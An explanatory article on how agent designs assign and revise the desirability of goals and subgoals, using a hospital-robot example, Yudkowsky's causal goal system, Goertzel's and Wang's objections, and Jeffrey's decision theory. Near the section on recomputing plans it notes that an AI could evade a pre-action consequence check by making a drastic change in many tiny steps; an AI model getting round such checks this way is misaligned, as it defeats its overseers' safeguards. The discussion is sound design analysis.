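# How Agent Designs Set and Revise the Desirability of Goals and Subgoals

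## Goals, subgoals and expected utility

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs and goals, such as a person or a robot with a job to do. Theories of how agents should choose usually give each goal a number, which is higher the more the agent favours that goal. An agent values some goals for themselves and pursues others only because they help it achieve something else, as when someone looks for the car keys in order to drive to work. Both kinds of goal compete for the agent's time and effort, so both need numbers, and the numbers have to change when the agent learns something or when its goals change. Since the 1960s, philosophers and AI researchers have given different accounts of where these numbers come from and which of them may change.

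### Outcomes, utilities and goals

An outcome is a result in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* show how demanding that is. Someone who cares only about being free of pain has two outcomes to rate, pain and no pain. If the same person also wants the admiration of others, "in pain" stops being an outcome, because it leaves the admiration open, and there are now four combinations to rate. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome:

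EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent does A. The agent should pick the action with the highest expected utility.

Outcomes have utility, while actions have expected utility. People often confuse the two because both are numbers, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) points out that wind speed and temperature can also both be expressed as numbers without being the same thing. In his example, a sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and penicillin raises her chance of living from 0.3 to 0.9, so giving her the drug has an expected utility of 0.9. The drug is valued only for its effect on her survival. If it turned out to cause pneumonia, the expected utility of giving it would fall sharply, but the utilities of her survival and death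 would not change.

That difference underlies the vocabulary of goals. A final goal is something the agent values for itself; Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early and detailed proposal for the goal system of an advanced AI, uses the word "supergoal". A subgoal is something the agent aims at only because it expects it to help bring about another goal, and that other goal is its parent goal. "Parent" names a relation, so a parent goal can be a subgoal in its turn: opening the car door serves getting into the car, which serves driving to work. Desirability is the general word for how much the agent favours an event, a state or a proposition, whether for itself or for what it leads to. (The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave every proposition a desirability, complete outcomes and vague possibilities alike.)

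In principle, an agent could choose actions without assigning numbers to subgoals, by working out how well each possible action would serve its final goals. In a June 2001 mailing-list message, *Re: ethics is knowable*, Yudkowsky calls subgoals "way stations" that save computing power. Chess programs show how large the saving is. Only winning matters in chess, but even the chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on searching vast numbers of moves, could not follow every line to the end of the game, so it also counted pieces and checked strategic positions.

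### A robot, a cupboard and a key

Suppose a hospital robot has to bring a medicine from a cupboard to a ward. Delivery has a utility of 100 and failure has a utility of 0. If the robot goes straight to the cupboard, which is probably locked, it has a 0.2 chance of delivering the medicine. Fetching the key first raises that chance to 0.9, but it uses time and battery, which lowers the utility of either outcome by 10.

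Since the robot cares about delivery and about the cost, there are four complete outcomes. Delivery without the detour has utility 100, delivery after it 90, failure without it 0, and failure after it −10. The two expected utilities are then:

- fetch the key: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80
- go straight to the cupboard: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20

The robot should fetch the key because doing so raises its expected utility by 60. This difference is the subgoal's differential desirability, which is the expected utility of acting on the subgoal minus that of not acting on it, including any utility lost in the process. A shorter calculation gives the same result. Fetching the key raises the probability of an outcome with utility 100 by 0.7 and uses up 10 units of utility, so the difference is 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60.

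Without the subtraction, fetching the key would get credit for the 20 that the robot could expect anyway. Adding the key's 60 to the 100 for delivery, for a total of 160, would also be a mistake, because the 60 is part of the same 100, anticipated before the delivery. An entry on the website LessWrong, *terminal vs instrumental*, makes the general point that the value of a means depends on what the agent expects to follow, so a sum of such values over a whole chain of events has no useful meaning.

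### The unit and the zero

The 100 in the example looks like a measured quantity, but a utility scale has no natural unit and no natural zero. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why. Someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok as a holiday and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. The ranking leaves open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and ask what chance of Cardiff would make the lottery exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If the answer is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale. One can then write 0, 0.75 and 1 for the three cities, or just as well 1, 4 and 5. Any utility function u can give way to a·u + b, with a positive, and the agent's choices stay the same. (Whether an agent has such a function in the first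 place depends on axioms about its preferences, which are in dispute.)

A designer who gets only the ranking of outcomes right may still build an agent that makes the wrong choice, because expected utility also depends on the size of the gaps between utilities. In the encyclopedia article *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker facing a 0.6 chance of rain has to decide whether to take an umbrella. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unburdened, 5 for dry with an umbrella and 0 for wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

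For the robot, doubling every utility and adding 7 changes the expected utilities from 80 and 20 to 167 and 47. The key's differential desirability becomes 120, which is the original 60 expressed in the new unit, because the added 7 drops out of the subtraction. Halving all the original utilities, including the cost, would make the key worth 30 and would not change what the robot does. Halving only the value of delivery would change what the robot favours, because the cost of 10 would then weigh twice as much against delivery.

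### The same robot in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, describes such an agent in different terms. A state is the situation the agent is in, an action is a move it can make there, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A reward is a number it receives for a single step. The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards if it follows a given policy. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that choosing a policy for the greatest expected sum of rewards is an instance of maximizing expected utility, so the robot's arithmetic applies here too.

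Fetching the key brings a reward of −10, but the state of holding it has a value of 90, because the robot then has a 0.9 chance of earning the reward of 100 for delivery. The starting state has a value of 80 if the robot's policy is to fetch the key and 20 if its policy is to go straight to the cupboard. The worth of a subgoal resembles value rather than reward. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes reward as immediate desirability and value as long-term desirability.

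Many designs also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor a little below 1 for each step of delay. In Murphy's example the factor is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The robot's figures here do not include discounting.

### Three ways a number can change

| Situation | Fetch the key | Go straight there | What the key is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
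| Delivery worth 100, chance without the key 0.2 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Delivery worth 50 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| Delivery worth 10 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Delivery worth 100, cupboard probably open | 80 | 85 | −5 |

The last row shows the effect of a changed belief. The robot learns that the cupboard is probably open, so its chance of delivering the medicine without the key is now 0.85. Fetching the key would add only 0.05 to the chance of delivery, a gain of 5 in expected utility, and would still subtract 10. The robot should therefore leave the key, even though the value of delivering the medicine hasn't changed. With delivery worth 100, the key is worth fetching only if the chance of delivering without it is below 0.8.

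An agent can stop wanting something, or want it again, without any change in its underlying preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone who wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. This person's likes and dislikes may not have changed. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* gives a numerical example, in which an AI wants a loud noise whose value stays at 100 throughout. The AI has seen that flashes of light, which it does not know are lightning, come before loud noises, and it is 80 per cent confident that flashing its own monitor will also produce one. Flashing carries a penalty of 1, and its differential desirability is 74.24. When the AI tries it and hears nothing, its confidence drops to about 17 per cent and the differential desirability to 14.99, which is still high enough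 for it to try again. After a second silence, the differential desirability falls slightly below zero and the AI gives up.

In the middle rows of the table, the parent goal, delivery, has lost value, while the robot's beliefs about keys and cupboards are unchanged. If delivery is worth 50, the key is worth 0.7 × 50 − 10 = 25. If delivery is worth 10, the key is worth −3, and the robot stops pursuing it. The break-even point is a little above 14. Halving the value of delivery more than halves the value of the key, because the cost stays the same. If an intermediate event has no cost of its own, its value falls in proportion to the goal's. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* gives an example in which a goal is worth 14.81, so an event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to it is worth 12.29. When something further up loses value, the goal falls to 10.06 and the event to 8.35.

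If delivery is itself a subgoal, it may lose value because the robot's beliefs about a higher goal change. Suppose delivery serves the patient's recovery, which is worth 200, and the medicine raises the chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.9. Delivery is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, as before. Now the robot learns that the patient is improving and has a 0.65 chance of recovering without the medicine. The medicine now raises the chance of recovery by only 0.25, so delivery is worth 0.25 × 200 = 50, and the key is worth 25. Both values fell because the robot learned something about the patient, although someone looking only at the key and delivery could mistake this for a change of goals. If delivery is a final goal, a drop in its value can't be explained this way, because its value doesn't derive from a higher goal.

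In the remaining case, someone changes a number directly from outside. Suppose a technician lowers the value of delivery from 100 to 10. The key's worth falls to −3, as in the table, though the robot has learned nothing about patients or cupboards. Alternatively, the technician might leave the value of delivery alone and add a bonus of 30 for holding the key, perhaps because the robot kept forgetting it. On an ordinary day the bonus does no visible harm, because the robot would fetch the key anyway. But when the cupboard is open, the key's worth is −5 + 30 = 25, so the robot fetches a key it does not need. It would do so even if delivery were worth nothing, since −10 + 30 is still 20. The robot now values holding the key for its own sake, whether or not the technician intended that.

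Yudkowsky warns AI designers against this shortcut in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Programmers who want an AI to concentrate on improving itself should not make self-improvement a final goal. They want it because a more capable AI could do people more good, and they should give the AI that reason so that the AI can calculate the desirability of self-improvement from it.

The advice assumes an answer to the question of which numbers in an agent are basic and which must follow from others, and the designs differ on this. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the utilities of complete outcomes as basic. These utilities are compatible with any beliefs, and together with the agent's beliefs they determine every other desirability. On this account, the robot's 100 would be basic and the key's 60 derived, and a bonus added to the key would be a new final goal. Someone who trains robots by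 reward may want to assign the key a number deliberately, to help the robot find its way to the cupboard. A hospital might regard even the 100 as only the robot's best estimate of what the ward needs, in which case that number should also change with the evidence.

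## The view that subgoals have no value of their own

On the strictest view, only final goals have desirability values of their own. The agent derives the value of everything else it aims at from those goals and its beliefs about what leads to them. Yudkowsky developed this view in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, calling the design a "causal goal system". If the agent favours A and expects B to lead to A, B takes on some of A's desirability, but only for as long as both conditions hold. Such a system would not include the technician's bonus of 30 for holding the key, because that bonus doesn't depend on any belief about what the key is good for.

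In a "cleanly causal" system, an agent's final goals, beliefs and decisions would describe it completely. A subgoal would be only a belief that one event leads to another, and its desirability would measure how far it leads to the final goals. In February 1999, Yudkowsky had already called goals a messy way of "caching" decisions, which means storing reasoning so that the agent need not repeat it in every situation. In another early mailing-list message, he wrote that subgoals have "no independent desirability", so they can form a hierarchy, a network or a loop, whichever best matches how the world works.

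Yudkowsky's intended final goal was "Friendliness", which roughly means giving people what they want for themselves and sparing them harm they have not chosen. Self-improvement, curiosity and all the AI's other pursuits would get their desirability from it. Friendliness would never have to overrule another goal, because an action that does nothing for Friendliness would have no desirability.

### How desirability passes back

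A subgoal receives less desirability from a goal when it is less likely to lead to that goal. In Yudkowsky's figures, achieving the goal has a desirability of 23.75 and not achieving it has 8.94, a difference of 14.81. Only this difference passes back, for the same reason that the robot's key was worth 60 and not 80. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to the goal therefore receives 83 per cent of 14.81, or 12.29. An earlier step with an even chance of leading to that event would receive half of 12.29, or about 6.1.

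Multiplying like this assumes that if C leads to B, and B leads to A, then C leads to A. This is usually true, but "leads to" only describes what happens in most cases, and C may produce B in a case where B doesn't lead to A. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone who needs to get into a car to drive to the supermarket. Ripping the door off with a steam shovel would get this person into the car, and being in the car normally leads to the supermarket, but nobody would expect to get there that way.

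In terms of probabilities, if C can bring about A only by way of B, then:

P(A | C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B and C)

An agent that works backwards one link at a time uses P(A | B), the chance that B leads to A in general, as the second factor. That is correct as long as it makes no difference how the agent got to B. Suppose the hospital robot can get the key by smashing a glass case, which sets off an alarm that seals the cupboard. The robot would certainly get the key, which normally gives it a 0.9 chance of delivering the medicine, but after the alarm the chance is 0. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses a programmers' term, "leaky abstraction", for the value of a means, because the agent sometimes has to discard the stored number and work out the expected utility of the whole plan.

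### The formula without subgoals

An agent with unlimited computing power could do that for every plan. Yudkowsky describes the calculation in words. In symbols, with w for a complete state of the world and a for an action, it is:

D(w) = Σ dᵢ × fᵢ(w)

D(a) = Σ P(w | a) × D(w)

The upper line sums over the final goals, where dᵢ is the desirability of goal i and fᵢ(w) is the degree to which w fulfils it. The lower line sums over all the states that the action might lead to. This is the expected-utility formula again, with the utility function written as a weighted sum. For the robot, delivery has a weight of 100 and making the detour has a weight of −10. Fetching the key still has an expected utility of 80, and going straight to the cupboard has one of 20, although the key has no weight of its own and only affects the probabilities.

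The weighted sum works only if the final goals are independent of one another, as Yudkowsky specifies. A left shoe and a right shoe are worth little separately, so a designer would have to treat the pair as one goal.

Subgoals save more work in longer plans. A robot with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ plans to choose from. If it can treat getting to the key and getting from there to the ward as separate problems of ten steps each, it has only 2 × 10¹⁰ to compare. A human planner also saves work by rejecting bad first moves. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a planner who sees that shooting oneself in the foot is a bad first move and drops every plan that starts with it. Applying the formula alone would mean rating each of those plans separately.

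The formula allows any number of final goals, but Yudkowsky's proposal had only one, and the word "supergoal" encouraged readers to look for a single goal. In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky called the word "a really poor choice of phrasing". He had meant "super" as "parent", as in a diagram where arrows run from each goal to the goals that serve it. People instead heard a goal that overrides all others, and some looked for a single simple principle, such as complexity, that a superintelligent AI could safely maximize. Yudkowsky replied that a utility function can have any number of terms and that human values need many, since a mother does not love her daughter as a means to something else. He regretted the word but did not change the rule for passing desirability back to subgoals. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek last updated in 2014, describes "supergoal"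 as a non-standard term from Yudkowsky's earlier writings.

### Giving up on a subgoal

The AI that flashes its monitor to make a loud noise does so because of what it believes about causes. It has observed a thunderstorm through a camera and a microphone. Loud noises followed the flashes of light within thirty seconds, and brighter flashes were followed sooner by louder noises. The AI also knows that light from its monitor shows up in the camera. It is 80 per cent confident that flashes cause noises, and it believes that if they do, a flash produces a noise 95 per cent of the time. It assigns the other 20 per cent to the correct explanation, that something else causes both.

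Besides the value of 100 for a noise and the cost of 1 for a flash, Yudkowsky's calculation includes a 1 per cent chance that real lightning will strike at the right moment, with a 95 per cent chance of a noise to follow:

- flash the monitor: 100 × (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.95) − 1 = 75.19
- do nothing: 100 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95
- difference: 74.24

The monitor gets almost all of its desirability from the belief that flashes cause noises, because a subgoal has to help cause the goal, not just correlate with it. If lightning causes both the flash and the thunder, a flash is still an excellent sign of thunder, but making a flash would not produce thunder.

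The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. If flashes cause noises, silence had a 5 per cent chance. If they do not, silence was practically certain. Each silence therefore divides the odds that flashes cause noises by 20. If h is the AI's probability that they do, the differential desirability simplifies to 94.05h − 1, which gives these figures:

| Silences so far | Odds that flashes cause noises | Probability | Differential desirability |
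|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 16.7% | 14.68 |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | 0.99% | −0.07 |

(Yudkowsky's main text gives 14.99 after one silence because it rounds the probability up to 17 per cent.) The AI's change of belief is enough to make it stop, so it needs no equivalent of pain or frustration.

The AI stops by a narrow margin, however. The break-even probability is about 1.06 per cent, and if a flash lowered desirability by 0.9 instead of 1, the AI would try a third time. Yudkowsky suspected, without proving it, that rating each attempt separately leads to the same decisions as planning the whole series in advance. That is true if the AI wants only one noise, since every failure makes the next attempt less attractive, but false if the AI will want noises again. A third flash loses 0.07 by itself, but it has a 0.94 per cent chance of revealing a method that works,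 and using that method for just one more noise would bring a gain of about 93. That chance is worth roughly 0.9, which is more than the loss, so the AI should flash again. The formula without subgoals gives the right answer here only if "action" covers the whole plan rather than a single flash.

### Curiosity and rare successes

Yudkowsky argues that an AI whose curiosity is only a subgoal need not lose it quickly, because the AI should expect most exploration to lead nowhere. Suppose it is 98 per cent confident that exploring leads to a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries. Each failure is then very weak evidence against that belief, and multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.999. A silent flash multiplied the odds by 0.05, which is why two failures could make the AI drop that subgoal. Without a single success from exploring, the AI's confidence is still 95 per cent after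 947 failures and 90 per cent after 1,694. It falls to 10 per cent after 6,086 failures and to 1 per cent after 8,483.

Yudkowsky does not assign a value to the discovery. If it is worth 100,000 and each try reduces desirability by 1, a try has a differential desirability of 97 at the start, fairly close to the 74.24 of the first flash. The AI would stop flashing after two failures and stop exploring after nearly 8,500. How long the agent pursues a subgoal therefore depends on both the subgoal's value and how often the agent expected it to fail.

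A young AI would not have the experience to estimate the 98 per cent figure itself, so the programmers would tell it that curiosity leads to discoveries, and it would treat their statement as evidence. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI starts with 10 per cent confidence in the claim. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the programmers would make the statement if it were true, and a 0.01 per cent chance if it were false. Hearing the statement raises its confidence to 99.9 per cent. This works only if the programmers are honest. If one in five of the things they call "99 per cent certain" turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to treat "99 per cent" as 80 per cent.

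Some rules of caution have the same structure. Leaving for the airport half an hour early usually wastes half an hour, but occasionally it prevents a missed flight, saving the price of a new ticket and a day of travel. An AI could follow such a rule as a subgoal even when it sees no particular reason to expect a delay.

Designers can look for whatever confidence and payoff will produce the behaviour they want, provided they believe the figures themselves. If they can't find a detailed justification, Yudkowsky lets them tell the AI just that the behaviour eventually leads to Friendliness. A causal system can imitate almost any lasting drive, because the drive can be rewritten as a belief in a rare, large payoff. The two behave differently if the belief is false. An AI that explores because it expects discoveries will eventually stop if there are none, while an AI with a built-in drive to explore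 will continue.

### Recomputing after a change

People usually revise their plans without effort. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who has pocketed the car keys to go and buy chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the shop. Driving there, getting into the car and having the keys all stop being useful for getting chocolate, so the person orders a chocolate pizza instead. An AI that stores a number for the desirability of each subgoal has to recompute those numbers, which is called change propagation. It can't just set them all to zero, because the person may also need the keys to get to work. Yudkowsky notes that a subgoal can lose one parent goal and gain another, or serve two at the same time.

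In a large network of subgoals, one piece of news may affect thousands of desirability values. Yudkowsky expected the computation to be trivial for an AI running on fast chips, which could recheck all the parent goals before any major action. If updating every value took too much computation, the AI could let some go out of date, as long as it regarded them as errors. It would correct more of them as it became more capable.

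Yudkowsky suggests using different standards for inventing a plan and for approving it. While inventing a plan, the AI relies on local rules of thumb and stored numbers. Before acting, it checks the complete path from the subgoal to the final goal. Checking only the finished plan takes much less computing power than checking every alternative along the way. The AI also has to decide how far ahead to look. Pushing a refrigerator out of a third-floor window requires more thought about consequences than opening a bottle of Coke, and the AI can distinguish such cases with a quick test, such as how much matter the action will move.

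The check has gaps. Yudkowsky concedes that if an AI ignores something while forming a plan, thinking of it afterwards only partly repairs the defect. The AI might also do something drastic in steps too small to trigger the check, for instance by altering its whole memory in a million separate decisions, each affecting 64 kilobytes. Yudkowsky thought programmers would solve this problem before any AI was capable of serious harm.

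### Goertzel's network of goals

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, did not build a fixed goal hierarchy into Novamente, the system he was developing. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002) describes goals as nodes in a network. Each node receives activation, which is roughly its share of the system's attention and effort. A designer can approximate Yudkowsky's hierarchy by constantly feeding activation to the node for Friendliness and encouraging the system to represent other goals as inheriting from it. This is only an approximation because a goal that also receives activation from elsewhere can stay active after its link to Friendliness is gone.

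Two months later, in an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) argued that in real value systems, basic values also draw some of their strength from derived ones. In a causal system, value passes only from delivery to the key. Goertzel also objected to Yudkowsky's placing Friendliness to humans at the top. In Goertzel's model of the mind, the "dual network", higher elements are more abstract than lower ones. Friendliness is a fairly concrete value, and Goertzel expected an AI that kept rewriting itself to overturn any hierarchy that put such a value above more general ones. Goertzel acknowledged that the dual network is only a hypothesis.

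Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, replied that this confuses the order of categories with the order of events. Furniture is a more abstract category than chair, but a goal is above its subgoals because they help cause it, whatever their level of abstraction. The reply is convincing as it applies to how desirability passes back from a goal to its subgoals. Opening a car door is no more concrete than driving the car, but it is still a means to driving it.

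It doesn't answer Goertzel's worry about drift. Suppose an AI makes a small mistake while modifying itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It will use that poorer judgement to guide the next modification, and the errors may accumulate. A causal system corrects a faulty subgoal by checking it against its parent goal, but a final goal has no parent, and any error in it passes down to everything else. Yudkowsky had noticed a related weakness in September 2000. Most tasks, such as playing chess, are the same whether or not the final goal is Friendliness, so what the AI learns would accumulate in its subgoals and leave the final goal "crystalline and brittle". (An AI could also treat its final goal as an estimate that needs correcting, which is a separate view.)

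In May 2002, Goertzel compared predicting the stability of a goal system to predicting the weather, and expected real study of the question to begin only with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison, arguing that an AI that understands what it is trying to improve makes choices rather than just drifting. Both relied on intuition, since the systems they were discussing did not exist.

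### Wang's independent subgoals

Pei Wang's objection is about resources. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes NARS, a reasoning system for an agent that never has enough knowledge or computing time. NARS starts from the goals it is given and uses its beliefs to derive others, much as a causal system does. Before the system acts on a derived goal, that goal adjusts the "desire-value" of an event, a number that pools the influence of all the goals considered so far. The system pursues only events whose desire-value is high enough, which keeps it from rushing into something that would wreck a more important goal.

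After that, the two designs differ. NARS does not permanently record which goal a subgoal came from, and it processes the subgoal independently, like any other goal. Wang argues that remembering and consulting all the links between goals and subgoals would be very inefficient, if not impossible. A subgoal may also still be useful after its parent goal is gone, because other goals may need it or the parent may return. The drawback is that a subgoal can end up working against the goal it came from.

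Suppose the ward cancels the medicine while the hospital robot is on its way to fetch the key. A causal robot that looks only at the current order will turn back, because the key no longer serves a purpose. A robot on Wang's model may carry on, and if the ward repeats the order ten minutes later, it will have the key ready. A causal robot could do equally well if it considered the chance, q, that the ward will repeat the order. The key adds 70 to the expected utility of a delivery worth 100, and fetching it subtracts 10, so fetching the key is worth 70q − 10. The robot should carry on if q is greater than one in seven. But it would need to estimate such a chance for every subgoal whose parent has lapsed, which takes time.

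### Does the causal design lose anything?

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* compares a causal goal system, in which subgoals have no value of their own, with an "associational" one, in which desirability spreads between things that resemble each other or occur together, and remains after the reason for it has gone. As a challenge to critics, Yudkowsky claimed that a causal system naturally produces useful behaviour that an associational one would need special effort to achieve, can reproduce any feature of an associational system equally well, and never needs significantly more computing. The book offers no proof of these claims.

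The monitor example supports the claim about behaviour. An associational AI that had seen lightning and heard thunder would come to value flashes, and would keep flashing its monitor even though no noise followed. But the example combines two faults, because the AI spreads value by association and never withdraws it. An AI that came to value flashes by association, but stopped valuing them when nothing followed, would also stop flashing its monitor. The example doesn't represent NARS fairly either, because NARS derives its goals from beliefs about what achieves what.

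The curiosity example and the cancelled order both suggest that, given enough knowledge and time, a causal system can reproduce any feature, as Yudkowsky claims. If keeping a subgoal is useful, some fact makes it useful, and a causal system can represent that fact as a belief. Wang's argument, however, is about agents that don't have the belief and lack the resources to work it out.

The claim about computing is the hardest to defend. Yudkowsky says that a well-designed causal system should never be more than 1 per cent slower than an associational one, yet the same chapter recommends approximations if full change propagation takes too much computation. Suppose a change in one parent goal affects 10,000 subgoals. Full propagation has to revisit all of them, while a system that updates only neighbouring nodes revisits a handful. Checking a single path before acting takes far less computation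 than full propagation, but the AI still uses outdated values when it decides which plans to consider. The check can stop the robot from fetching a key it no longer needs, but it can't find a better plan that was never considered because of those outdated values.

A causal system with limited computing power will also contain subgoals whose reasons no longer hold. An AI of Yudkowsky's design would treat them as mistakes and correct them when it had enough computing power, whereas Wang considers them an unavoidable part of intelligence and the source of some of its best results, such as people's enjoyment of art and games.

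## The view that every proposition has a desirability

In a causal goal system, desirability starts at the final goals and passes back to whatever leads to them. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, introduced in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), has no such starting point. Acts, goals and subgoals are all propositions, statements that can be true or false, and each has a probability and a desirability. "The robot fetches the key", "the robot delivers the medicine" and "it is raining" all have both. An act is special only because the agent can make it true at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions as a possible weakness that agents seem to assess their own options as an outside observer would.

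In Jeffrey's sense, a proposition's desirability is its news value, meaning how much the agent would welcome learning that it is true. Bradley (2007) points out in *The kinematics of belief and desire* that this differs from how good it would be to make the proposition true.

### Desirability as an average

The theory's central axiom is a rule for the word "or". If A and B are incompatible, then:

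Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The desirability of "A or B" lies between those of A and B, and closer to that of the more probable one. The hospital robot can fetch the key in two incompatible ways, with a delivery to follow or without one. If A and B in the axiom stand for these two ways, their probabilities add up to the probability of fetching the key, and the axiom becomes:

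Des(fetch) = P(deliver | fetch) × Des(fetch and deliver) + P(fail | fetch) × Des(fetch and fail)

For the robot this comes to 80, which is the key's expected utility. If a proposition X can come true in more than two ways, repeating the step for each of them gives:

Des(X) = Σ P(Xᵢ | X) × Des(Xᵢ)

The sum runs over any set of mutually incompatible propositions Xᵢ that together cover all the ways X can come true. The desirability of each Xᵢ can itself be an average over more specific cases, so the Xᵢ need not be complete outcomes.

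Jeffrey set the zero of the scale at a tautology, a proposition that is bound to be true and so is never news, such as "the robot fetches the key or it doesn't". If the robot is equally likely to fetch the key (desirability 80) or leave it (desirability 20), the tautology has a desirability of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 on the original scale. Subtracting 50 from every number puts the tautology at 0, fetching the key at +30 and leaving it at −30.

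These two figures depend on how likely the robot thinks it is to fetch the key. If the chance is 0.9, the average is 74, so fetching the key is at +6 and leaving it is at −54. The difference between them, which is the key's differential desirability, is still 60. To choose well, the robot has to compare its options with each other, not with zero.

The desirability of delivery is also an average. With even odds of fetching the key, delivery after the detour has a probability of 0.45 and delivery without it has a probability of 0.10. Delivery therefore has a desirability of (0.45 × 90 + 0.10 × 100) / 0.55 = 91.8, not 100, and failure has a desirability of −1.1. Weighting these by their probabilities, 0.55 and 0.45, gives 50 again. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, count it as an advantage of Jeffrey's theory that the result is the same however the agent divides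 up the possibilities. The older theory of the statistician Leonard Savage requires the agent to start from complete outcomes, which real agents can seldom describe.

### Recovering the numbers from preferences

A designer can write probabilities and desirabilities into a robot, but someone observing an agent can infer them only from its preferences. In 1966 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if these preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a desirability function that together reproduce them.

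The conditions require the agent to be able to rank every combination of propositions formed with "and", "or" and "not", except for impossible ones. Each proposition must also be endlessly divisible into more specific ones, for instance by the outcomes of extra coin tosses. The ranking must be complete, transitive and free of sudden jumps. It must also satisfy a condition called Averaging, which places "A or B" between A and B whenever A and B are incompatible.

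The remaining condition, Impartiality, is less obvious. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, A and B, and C is a better proposition incompatible with both. If the agent is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B must be equally probable. Otherwise, C would account for more of the probability of the disjunction containing the less probable proposition, and the agent would prefer that disjunction. The agent should therefore still be indifferent if C is replaced with any other proposition incompatible with both. Jeffrey defended the condition by admitting, "The axiom is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

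The theorem does not single out one pair of functions. With the tautology at zero, a small number c turns any suitable pair into another that gives the same ranking:

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × Des(X))

Des′(X) = Des(X) / (1 + c × Des(X))

The only restriction on c is that the bracket must stay positive for every proposition. With c = 0.01, and a biased coin whose outcome doesn't matter to the robot, the numbers change like this:

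| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot fetches the key | 0.50 | +30 | 0.65 | +23.1 |
| The robot leaves the key | 0.50 | −30 | 0.35 | −42.9 |
| The coin lands heads | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

Both versions give the same order of preference, but the robot considers heads more probable than fetching the key in one and less probable in the other. This freedom disappears if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, since only c = 0 then keeps every bracket positive. The philosopher James Joyce would add conditions on which propositions the agent considers more probable, and Bradley has shown that adding "if" statements to the propositions also makes the probabilities unique. The freedom is not a problem for a robot that already has its probabilities and desirabilities, but it limits what anyone could learn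 about the robot's beliefs from its choices.

### Desirability on a supposition

The value of one thing often depends on another. In Bradley's example, sunshine makes a picnic better and a picnic makes sunshine better, so news of both is worth more than the two pieces of news separately. Bradley defines the conditional desirability of X, given A, as what X adds once A is in place:

Des(X | A) = Des(A and X) − Des(A) + Des(T)

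T is the tautology, so the last term is zero on Jeffrey's scale. Bradley supports the formula with a rough argument about trade. Suppose someone would pay 5 for A, 3 for X if A were already true, and 10 for both together. A trader could sell them the pair for 10, then buy back X for 3 and A for 5, for a profit of 2.

Conditional desirability can help to recover a distinction that Jeffrey's theory seems to lose, between wanting something for itself and wanting it for the sake of something else. The key could have a desirability of +30 whether the robot wants it for itself or for the sake of the delivery. But supposing that the delivery succeeds, fetching the key is worth 10 less than leaving it, and the same is true supposing that the delivery fails. The robot therefore wants the key only because it makes delivery more likely. With the technician's bonus of 30, fetching the key is worth 20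 more than leaving it in both cases, so by the same comparison, the key is a final goal.

### Changing one number and keeping the rest in step

A conditional desirability is an attitude the agent holds now. *Conditional desirability* distinguishes it from the attitude the agent would have after learning that the condition holds. A rule of revision has to connect the two. In Bradley's simplest case, a dinner guest prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. After phoning the hosts and learning that it will be fish, the guest should prefer to bring white.

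Often the evidence only shifts probabilities. Let the propositions Aᵢ be incompatible and cover every possibility, and let a star mark the new numbers. If the agent's attitudes conditional on each Aᵢ stay the same, Bradley's rule, with the tautology at zero, is:

Des\*(X) = Σ Des(X and Aᵢ) × P\*(Aᵢ | X) − k

k = Σ Des(Aᵢ) × P\*(Aᵢ)

The number k is how much better or worse the world has turned out to be than the agent expected. Subtracting it returns the tautology's desirability to zero.

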